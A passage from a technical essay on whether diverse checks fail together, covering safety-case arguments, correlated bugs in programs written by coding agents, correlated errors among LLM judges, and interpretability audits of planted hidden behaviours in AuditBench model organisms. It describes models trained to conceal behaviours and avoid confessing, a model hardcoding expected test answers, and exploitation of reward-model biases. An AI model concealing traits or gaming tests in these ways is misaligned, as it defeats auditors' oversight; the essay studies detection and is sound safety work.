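Regulators face this problem when they decide whether a system is safe enough to use. Many ask for a "multi-legged" argument, in which separate lines of evidence support the same claim. A British defence standard, for example, suggested one leg based on a logical proof that the software is correct and another based on statistical testing. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) lists other combinations in use. One leg may assess how well the developers worked and the other the finished product. A simple second leg may make up for a known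 weakness in the first. Two teams may also analyse the same evidence without talking to each other.

They treat each leg as a claim, some evidence and the assumptions that connect the two. Take the claim that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. About 4,600 demands without a failure give the assessor 99% confidence in it, provided that the test demands resemble those in real use and that the testers can recognize a wrong answer. If the assessor is only 99% sure of these assumptions, and counts the claim as false when they fail, then

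doubt ≤ 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

so a 1% chance that the assumptions are wrong doubles the doubt. More tests shrink the first term but not the second. However long the program runs without failing, doubt can't be shown to be below 1%, and the only way forward is evidence of another kind.

Proof and testing can make up for each other's weaknesses. A mathematical proof can establish with near certainty that a program matches its specification, so the main doubt is whether the specification describes what the engineers want. Testing against the engineers' real requirements could expose a wrong specification, and the proof covers inputs that no tester tried.

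Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if each alone gives 90% confidence and both together give 99%. They think independence is as unlikely for arguments as for programs, though they allow that two legs could in theory give more than 99%. They also point to a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about how accurate these estimates were, despite the variety of laboratories and rival groups around the world.

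Two legs can depend on each other through the specification. The proof compares the program with the specification, and the testers may have used the same specification to build their oracle, meaning their way to tell whether each output is correct. If the specification is wrong, both legs can support a faulty program. Suppose each leg leaves 10% doubt, half of it about the shared specification. Even if the legs are otherwise independent, together they leave about 5.3% doubt, instead of the 1% they would leave if they were fully independent. Adding more legs that rely on the same specification could never bring the doubt below 5%.

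Something similar could happen in an audit if the auditor trained a probe on examples labelled honest or dishonest and judged an activation oracle by the same labels. A mistaken idea of what dishonesty looks like would then lead to errors with both methods, however differently they work.

The same questions arise in the safety cases that AI developers have started to write, which are structured arguments that a model is safe to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument about cyber misuse in which every claim must hold, and predicts that high confidence will be very hard to reach, especially for claims about future events. It suggests that several diverse arguments for one claim might help, but leaves that for later work. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a method for calculating the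 confidence a structured argument gives, and includes arguments that combine testing with static analysis.

### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled the two-legged argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Their network has six variables: the program's failure rate, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the result of the proof, the results of the tests, and whether the assessor accepts the claim. They studied the best possible outcome, in which the proof succeeds and the tests reveal no failures. In one plausible example, adding the proof reduced the remaining doubt to a third of what it was with the tests alone.

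But they also found cases where a completely successful second leg left the assessor less confident than the first leg alone. In a simplified example of one way this can happen, 950 of 1,000 similar projects have a correct specification. Of these, 800 have a good program and 150 a bad one. In the other 50 projects, both the specification and the program are wrong.

| | Projects | Pass the tests | Also pass the proof |
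|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, good program | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Correct specification, bad program | 150 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, bad program | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Share of good programs | 80% | 93% | 83% |

The tests catch most of the bad programs written to a correct specification, but none of those written to a wrong one, because the oracle is wrong too. The proof is difficult when the specification is complete and demanding, and succeeds for only a quarter of the good programs. It is easy when the specification wrongly omits requirements. A successful proof therefore suggests that the specification may omit requirements, which also casts doubt on the tests. Confidence rises from 80% to 93% after the tests pass, then drops to 83% after the proof succeeds.

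If the proof succeeded 80% of the time for good programs, as it does under a wrong specification, confidence would rise slightly, to 94%. The effect on confidence therefore depends on whether success is more likely when the shared assumption is false. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often real experts would hold beliefs that lead to this result. When several methods all find nothing wrong with a model, an auditor should at least ask whether that agreement is more likely if their shared assumption is false. The methods may agree because the model is sound or because the prompts never bring out the trait, and in the second case they would very likely all find nothing.

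### A channel that may be perfect

An assessor can multiply probabilities without knowing any covariance when one of two systems is plausibly perfect, meaning that no design fault would ever make it fail, however long it was in use. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) starts from the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could plausibly argue that its design was perfect.

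Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B isn't perfect. We can picture pB as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable engineers, using comparable methods, might have produced. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The reactor is unprotected only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
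2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or not before any demand arrives, and this is the same for every demand. A's failure on one demand therefore carries no information about it, and the probabilities multiply:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

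An assessor can't multiply two failure rates like this, but the multiplication works here because only A's failure depends on the input. The drawback is that pB is a much stricter measure than a failure rate, since a program that fails once in a billion demands is very reliable but still counts as imperfect.

Littlewood and Rushby set three conditions on the property claimed for B. It must guarantee that B never fails on any demand, and it must belong to the program as a whole. The uncertainty about it must be pure chance, not doubt about some further fact that an assessor could investigate. "Has a valid proof of correctness" doesn't qualify, because a program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so a proof is only evidence for perfection.

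An assessor never knows pA and pB exactly, and the beliefs about them may be linked, since anything that suggests the engineers misunderstood the requirements should raise both. Littlewood and Rushby put all of this dependence into one number, C, the probability that some problem common to both channels makes them certain to fail. The bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × pB

If pA and pB are each 1 in 1,000 and C is 1 in 100,000, then pA × pB + C is about 1.1 in 100,000, and C accounts for nearly all of it. Improving both channels tenfold would cut the product from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million, but the total would only fall to about 1 in 100,000. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends claiming a probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failures.

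It takes a lot of work to support even the claim that B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Someone may have translated the requirements into mathematics incorrectly, the program that runs may differ from the model that the proof covers, and the proof software may itself be faulty. Littlewood and Rushby would allow a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for faulty proof software and most of the rest for the first two problems. They cite a study in which mechanical analysis found flaws in most of the formal specifications it examined, some of which came from industry. If B fails any test in the final assessment, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers must replace the whole channel.

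### Could an interpretability method play this part?

Suppose an auditor has one method that misses 30% of bad models and is 80% sure that a second never misses any. If nothing misleads both methods, they both miss a bad model at most 6% of the time, and the auditor doesn't need to estimate φ. That would help a great deal, because there are few model organisms from which to estimate it. The auditor also needs far less confidence in the second method than a nuclear regulator would require in a shutdown system.

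No current interpretability method comes close to supporting the 80%. A perfect method catches every model that has the trait, so one miss shows that a method isn't perfect. Every tool in AuditBench missed more than 30% of the models. These misses count whether or not the AI agent using the tool caused them, because the claim has to cover the whole check. Even 460 catches in a row would only support a miss rate below one in a hundred, not the claim that the method never misses.

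The remaining evidence would have to come from how the method works. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of activations, and a programmer could prove that the code computes the sum correctly. That wouldn't show that the probe detects the trait, just as proving that a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. The probe misses a model that has the trait if the trait doesn't show up in that sum, and none of the methods described earlier comes with an argument that a trait must leave the trace the method looks for. The nearest thing to a possibly perfect check on an AI model is a cryptographic checksum, which shows whether anyone has altered its weights. That works because "unaltered", unlike "honest", has an exact definition.

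A combination of checks must also limit false alarms, since a check that flags every model never misses a bad one but is useless. Littlewood and Rushby model unnecessary shutdowns with a separate probability that B is imperfect in this respect.

An auditor could argue for perfection more easily by narrowing the claim, for example to traits that someone instilled with one known training procedure. C would then have to include the chance that a real bad model got its trait in some other way, and that chance could be close to 1 for models that went wrong during ordinary training.

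## Programs and judgements produced by AI models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and two studies from 2026 examine whether those versions fail on the same inputs. Other researchers have asked the same question about models' judgements, and their results are directly relevant to audits because some checks on AI models, including activation oracles, are themselves language models.

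### The launch interceptor again

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents instead of students. A coding agent lets a language model write, run and correct code by itself. They gave the original specification, word for word, to five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running a total of 23 models. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for 69 attempts in all. Like the students, the agents received fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing decimal numbers.

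Of these programs, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve were never produced in the required form, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's. In this table, the two figures for AI programs that assume independent failures come from the programs' failure counts.

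| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures of the average vote of three, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |
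| The same, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

By Knight and Leveson's measure, the AI programs look less dependent than the students' programs. Their coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs in 1986. But a vote of three AI programs failed 3.5 times as often as a vote of three student programs, even though the AI programs were individually more reliable.

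The two results are compatible because an input counts as one coincident failure whether two programs fail on it or twenty do. The published figures for single programs, pairs and groups of three are consistent only if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of the 18 (eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal) failed on no other inputs. Two further programs both failed on ten other inputs, which brings the total to 429 coincident failures.

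### One mistake in eighteen programs

The mistake behind the 419 inputs affects two of the fifteen launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, the circumcircle is larger than the smallest enclosing circle. For example, a circle of radius 5 encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake answers that they don't.

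The fault causes failures so rarely that a program containing it can pass acceptance testing. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the 419 inputs have a difficulty of 18/48, or about 0.38. Because this is below one half, larger votes help, and a vote among all 48 programs would have been right every time. But the improvement is slow, as a vote of five programs drawn at random from the 48 would have failed on about 111 inputs per million, compared with 131 for a vote of three.

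Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, because voting cut the average failure rate to a third. However, more than half of the failures came from the worst program. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs per million and the average vote of three on about 123. Voting mostly protected against that one program and did little about the mistake the others shared. All eleven Codex programs that passed acceptance ran without a failure, so a buyer who had known to trust Codex would have done better than by voting.

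Changing the language or the agent didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents and 34 of 52 written by the same agent. A misunderstanding of geometry doesn't depend on the programming language, and the models presumably learned geometry from largely the same texts.

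### A specification that seemed sound

Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that their specification had been "carefully 'debugged'" before use, but Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity about angles in it that concerns two other launch conditions. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle on the opposite side from the reference program, so they sometimes gave different results when the angle was very close to the threshold.

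Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their counts don't support this for the shared failures. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, so the circumcircle fault explains the 419 inputs, and the ambiguity about angles can account for at most ten of the 429. The question about circles is clear, but many agents answered a different one. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but no known published study tests this.

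The experiment covers one small problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so another run would give somewhat different counts. The finding that a single fault dominates is also fragile, because only one pair of programs would have failed together if the agents had got the circle right.

### Two hundred contest problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more problems, using 224 programming-contest tasks and leaving out those that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. Twelve models attempted each task in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs.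 The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson screened their versions.

For each pair of programs that failed at least one further test, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. Two programs that each fail three tests out of ten would share 0.9 failures on average if they failed independently. The score is the difference between the observed and expected numbers, divided by its standard deviation under independence. Two programs that fail the same three tests out of ten score 3, and programs that fail independently score 0 on average.

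The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures overlap more on difficult inputs. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the score also rises with the number of tests. The score is the correlation φ multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, so equal correlations would give a score about 1.5 times as high on the edge cases. The observed ratio was 1.7.

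To measure how much voting helped, the researchers counted a program or a vote as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if each program's failures had fallen on random tests. A result of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
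|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Over all combinations, voting achieved 0.43 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.44 with five. It raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the program counts, in which only 68% of the programs that passed the screening were fully correct. Averaging problem by problem can shift the result, but this is a large shift, so the comparisons between rows are more reliable than the absolute levels.

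Of the kinds of forced diversity in the table, only the choice of model made much difference, and the effect depended on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and voting among versions from these two models achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But lower correlation doesn't necessarily make a pair more reliable. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 0.97 of the problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 0.98.

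### Different failures with one cause

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems, mainly those where failures overlapped most or least. In one problem with little overlap, programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the 34 relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of on where the values lay, and this one misconception made different programs fail on different tests.

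In one problem with high overlap, 254 programs looped through many steps where a single calculation would do, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

When a shared misconception makes programs fail on different inputs, as with the cosine fault in 1986, a vote can still mask the failures. But finding that few failures coincide on a small set of tests is weak evidence about other inputs, where the same misconception might make every program fail at once.

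The study mostly used small or inexpensive models, and newer models solve such problems far more often. Some of the tasks, which date from 2021 or earlier, may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers doubt that memorized solutions explain the overlap, because the strongest models' failures were the least correlated with those of other models.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

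Developers can test a program by comparing its output with a known answer. Judgements are harder to check, and developers increasingly leave them to models. In this literature, a judge is a language model that assesses another model's answer, for instance by choosing the better of two.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar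 in size. More accurate models also did so more often, even after controlling for these factors.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people and models both pick some wrong answers more often than others. But a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it assesses will mark that mistake as correct, whatever the reason they share it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge can't recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

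Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether using an unrelated judge removes this bias. They measured how similar two models' answers were beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, then had nine judges mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues had, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

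Errors can be correlated in a panel of judges, as they are in a panel of programs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

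### How many votes a panel is worth

Several researchers express this loss as the number of independent judges that would give equally precise information. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)φ times what it would be under independence. Their effective number is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

As more judges join the panel, the number of independent judges it is worth rises toward a limit of 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

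Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that chose the better of two answers.

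| Panel | Judges | Average φ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The effective number describes the average of the votes, but an auditor who raises the alarm when any check flags a problem needs to know how often all the judges are wrong together. Kohli's counts are more useful for this. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

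Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answers left the correlation almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on such tasks. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as what most people thought.

The three leading models in Hossain's panel were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation was similar for leading models from different companies (0.42) and for three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

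Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. This may also explain why Nogueira's stronger models appeared to have more distinctive failures, while Kim and Goel found that capable models make similar mistakes. A strong model stands out among mostly weak models because it avoids the simple mistakes they share, but its failures can still resemble those of other strong models.

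Mixing strong and weak judges therefore produced the panel with the highest effective number, but that panel was right on 91.5% of the test items, compared with 93.3% for a vote of the three leading models. Littlewood and colleagues' warning against choosing a pair of programs only because their failures are uncorrelated also applies to judges.

An average correlation can also hide dangerous dependence. Hossain and colleagues changed the labels on up to 20% of their items so that judges biased towards an answer's position would be wrong together on them. When they changed 20% of the labels, the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's apparent effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6. But decisions supported by at least three-quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time. The test was artificial, but an auditor should worry most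 about this pattern, in which a few checks fail together on one particular kind of case.

### Hard cases or shared habits

Models could make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone, or because the models were trained in similar ways. Several of these researchers tried to separate these causes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli sorted items by how much people disagreed about them, and differences in difficulty explained just 7% of the panel's shortfall from independence on the main task. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how many of the small open models got an item wrong, and the correlation between leading models barely changed.

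These results show that difficulty for people, or for weak models, doesn't explain most of the overlap between strong models. They don't rule out difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, which is always relative to a particular population of programs or judges. An item may be easy for people and small models but still mislead most leading models. That kind of difficulty can only be measured on the leading models themselves, where it is the same thing as a shared tendency to err.

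Checks that work in different ways may share fewer errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested AI judges and a fixed list of rules on 560 actions by AI agents that should be blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of 1.1%. The rule list missed 13.4%, and its overlap with one of the judges was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Yang couldn't determine how much of the two judges' overlap came from hard cases, since the estimate ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how he defined a miss and measured difficulty.

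## Interpretability methods tried on the same models

In Yang's test, a fixed list of rules and an AI judge missed largely different actions. Interpretability methods also differ in how they work, so an auditor might hope that they miss different models. Testing this would require running two methods several times each on the same models and recording which models each one misses. Several teams have tried different methods on the same models, but most wanted to know which method works best rather than how much the misses overlap.

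### What the methods have in common

Interpretability methods that use different mathematics can start from the same data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on 61 model organisms. Steering and both lenses used the same measurements of how each organism's activations differed from the original model's on 10,000 ordinary prompts and answers. The two lenses are also identical at the model's last layer.

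The AuditBench tools shared 50 prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues computed one of their two steering directions from examples in the same collection of prompts. They also chose the steering strength and the filters for the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens by trying different settings on the same 12 models and scoring the results with the same classifier. Popov and Littlewood's point about shared tests applies here, since a weakness that those 12 models don't expose will probably remain in all three tools. All 12 had been trained to hide their behaviour with the less effective of two methods, and the tools later did worse on models trained with the other method.

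Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also acted as the investigator that turned each tool's output into guesses, and it chose which of the sparse autoencoder's features to pass on. Even two different judges often make the same mistake, so using one model for all the tools could make their failures more correlated.

Researchers also reuse one another's model organisms. At least three other studies have tested new methods on the AuditBench models. Szablewski's team took one of its three traits, a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, partly from earlier work. People who develop methods on the same few models will tend to fix the same weaknesses in their methods and overlook the same remaining ones.

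Researchers can only plant bad traits they have thought of. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench come from one team's list, just as one team chose the faults in the railway signalling experiment. A trait that no researcher has imagined isn't in any test set, and the methods may all miss it for the same reason.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen set-ups

The main AuditBench models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four of them. One behaviour is constant flattery, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a model either on documents describing researchers who discover the behaviour in a fictional model, or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the model not to confess, in one of two ways. The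 first used conversations in which another model had rewritten any confession. The second, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator could chat with the model in all thirteen set-ups, and in twelve of them it also had one other tool. Five of these tools were white-box, meaning they used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The other seven were black-box and used only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, the investigator could make the model begin its answer with chosen words, or have it write the user's side of a conversation. Three of the black-box tools were "scaffolded", meaning a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. The experiment ran each combination of model and set-up 16 times, for a total of 11,648 audits.

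The share of the 16 runs in which a set-up misses a model estimates how difficult that model is for the set-up. Littlewood and Miller's theory uses this difficulty to predict shared misses. The estimate is rough because a true miss rate of 50% could easily appear as anything from 38% to 62%.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained from documents with the simpler concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained from demonstrations with KTO. White-box tools helped with the first group, where the best of them, activation oracles, beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. In the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

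The difference in miss rates between the two groups is enough to produce correlated misses. Suppose two tools each have the average miss rates, 48.7% in the first group and 77.8% in the second, and miss independently within each group. Across both groups, they would both miss 42.1% of the time, compared with 40.0% if their misses were independent overall, which is a correlation φ of about 0.09. The training method affects every tool, as a broken sensor affected every team's program in the NASA experiment.

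Detection also varied by behaviour. Ordinary conversation was usually enough to reveal flattery or a tendency to encourage emotional attachment, which show up in nearly every answer. Behaviours that depend on the situation were much harder to detect. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, possibly because the generic prompts did not trigger it. When a scaffolded tool had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with the simpler concealment training, and in 14 of 16 on the corresponding demonstration-trained model.

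White-box tools did much better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and the activation oracle in 14, though two scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. The two white-box tools therefore succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, as we would expect if they have similar difficulty functions.

### One investigator behind every tool

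AuditBench measures the success rate of an investigator using a tool, so multiplying two miss rates would count the investigator's own abilities twice. Suppose that both set-ups include chat, which reveals the behaviour in the same 40% of models each time, and that each of two tools independently reveals it in 20% of the rest. Each set-up then misses 48% of models. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 23%, but the true figure is 38%, because the second chat session reveals nothing that the first didn't. The correlation between the two set-ups' misses would be 0.62, even though the tools were independent on the models that chat missed.

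The effect of a real tool is harder to isolate because a tool can also make the investigator worse. One black-box tool supplied summaries of automated test conversations, and investigators who read them questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of these investigators spent their questions on ideas taken from the summaries. They found some behaviours that the summaries revealed but missed others that investigators normally find with chat alone, so the same investigator can have different blind spots with each set-up. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which sent investigators after false leads. On the easiest group of models, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and steering lowered it by 11.

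Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, without asking the investigator to find the answer. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators responded with generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A black-box tool's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators mistook this for a wish to please the user.

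Misses of this kind come from the investigator, so holding out another tool for the same investigator won't necessarily prevent them. A better investigator might reduce the misses of all the tools. It might also lower the correlation between the tools' misses if the remaining ones came from the tools' different blind spots, or raise it if they came from traits that left no evidence for any tool to find.

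### Reading the weights instead of the activations

A method can avoid the shared prompts by examining the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts the original model's weights from those of the model under audit. For AuditBench models, most of the resulting tables of differences have one strong component and several weak ones. The researchers kept only the strongest, hoping that it carried the planted behaviour and that the weaker ones carried the training to conceal it. They then gave the reduced model 15 prompts that invited a confession and allowed another AI model, GPT-5, ten guesses at the behaviour from the answers, as in AuditBench.

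The method succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models trained from documents but on 18% to 38% of those trained from demonstrations. In one example, the reduced model described something close to the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, which the white-box tools in AuditBench hadn't helped to find. But it did badly on most behaviours that depend on context, such as adding hidden messages only when the model believes it is generating training data.

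Results thus still depended on how the trait was trained in, even when a method read a different part of the model. The researchers suggest that training on documents teaches a model to describe its behaviour as well as carry it out. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. Removing the concealment can at best return a model to that state, so it won't produce a confession from a model that never learned to describe its trait.

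The new method's success rates and AuditBench's averages for its easiest and hardest groups give a rough estimate of the correlation this could cause. If misses are independent within each group, the correlation between the new method and an average AuditBench tool would be between 0.15 and 0.24. The studies used different investigators and may have used different base models, so the estimate only shows that a shared dependence on training could matter even for methods that read different things.

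The method also did poorly on a model that exploited many separate biases in the system that scored its answers during training. Keeping one component revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three revealed three of the 52. AuditBench models have one planted behaviour each, which suits a method that keeps one component.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* pairs this white-box method with a black-box one that amplifies the differences between two models' word probabilities, so that words the audited model would normally suppress appear in its output. Running both methods on AuditBench is useful because their results could be compared for each model.

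*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* tried a method that translates activations into text and checks the translation by reconstructing the activations from it. The paper evaluated the method with two AuditBench tests that don't involve an investigator. The first is whether a classifier can guess the behaviour from all the output together, and the second is whether at least a tenth of the individual outputs are strong evidence for it. A tool can pass the second test and fail the first, so whether two methods miss the same model depends partly on which test is used.

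### The same trait, trained in different ways

In AuditBench, a model may be hard to audit simply because it shows its behaviour less often. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless traits in small models: the false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each trait in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often when the subject came up. They also checked that the models rarely showed the trait at other times, and left out versions that an investigator could identify from ordinary outputs.

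The seven versions still differed greatly in how easily the interpretability methods could find the trait. Two kinds of training generally made it harder to find. In one, the researchers changed part of the developers' original preference data, so the model learned the trait along with everything else. In the other, an ordinary model learned the trait by imitating a model that already had it. These imitating models were usually much harder to interpret than the models trained directly.

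Among the other kinds of training, the order of difficulty changed with the method, the trait and the base model. So some of the difficulty is shared by the methods, and some is specific to each one. This is the most encouraging evidence here for combining methods, but it comes from only three traits in models with about a billion parameters. Average success rates also can't show how often two methods failed on the same run.

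The results also suggest that the usual model organisms are too easy. Researchers normally plant a trait by training a finished model on material about little else. Earlier work cited by Szablewski and colleagues found that this leaves a trace in the activations even on text unrelated to the trait, and that mixing in unrelated training material weakens the trace. Several methods may succeed on the same model because they all detect this trace. If a trait arose during ordinary training and left no such trace, they could all lose their main clue.

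*How to train your model organism* recommends checking whether an organism has kept its general abilities and whether its outputs and activations still look natural, as well as whether it has the trait. In the clinical models it covers, training on pairs of better and worse answers kept the organism closer to the original model than training on examples of the desired answers did. Two methods tested only on unnatural organisms could appear to fail on different models for reasons that would never arise in a real audit.

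### Other direct comparisons

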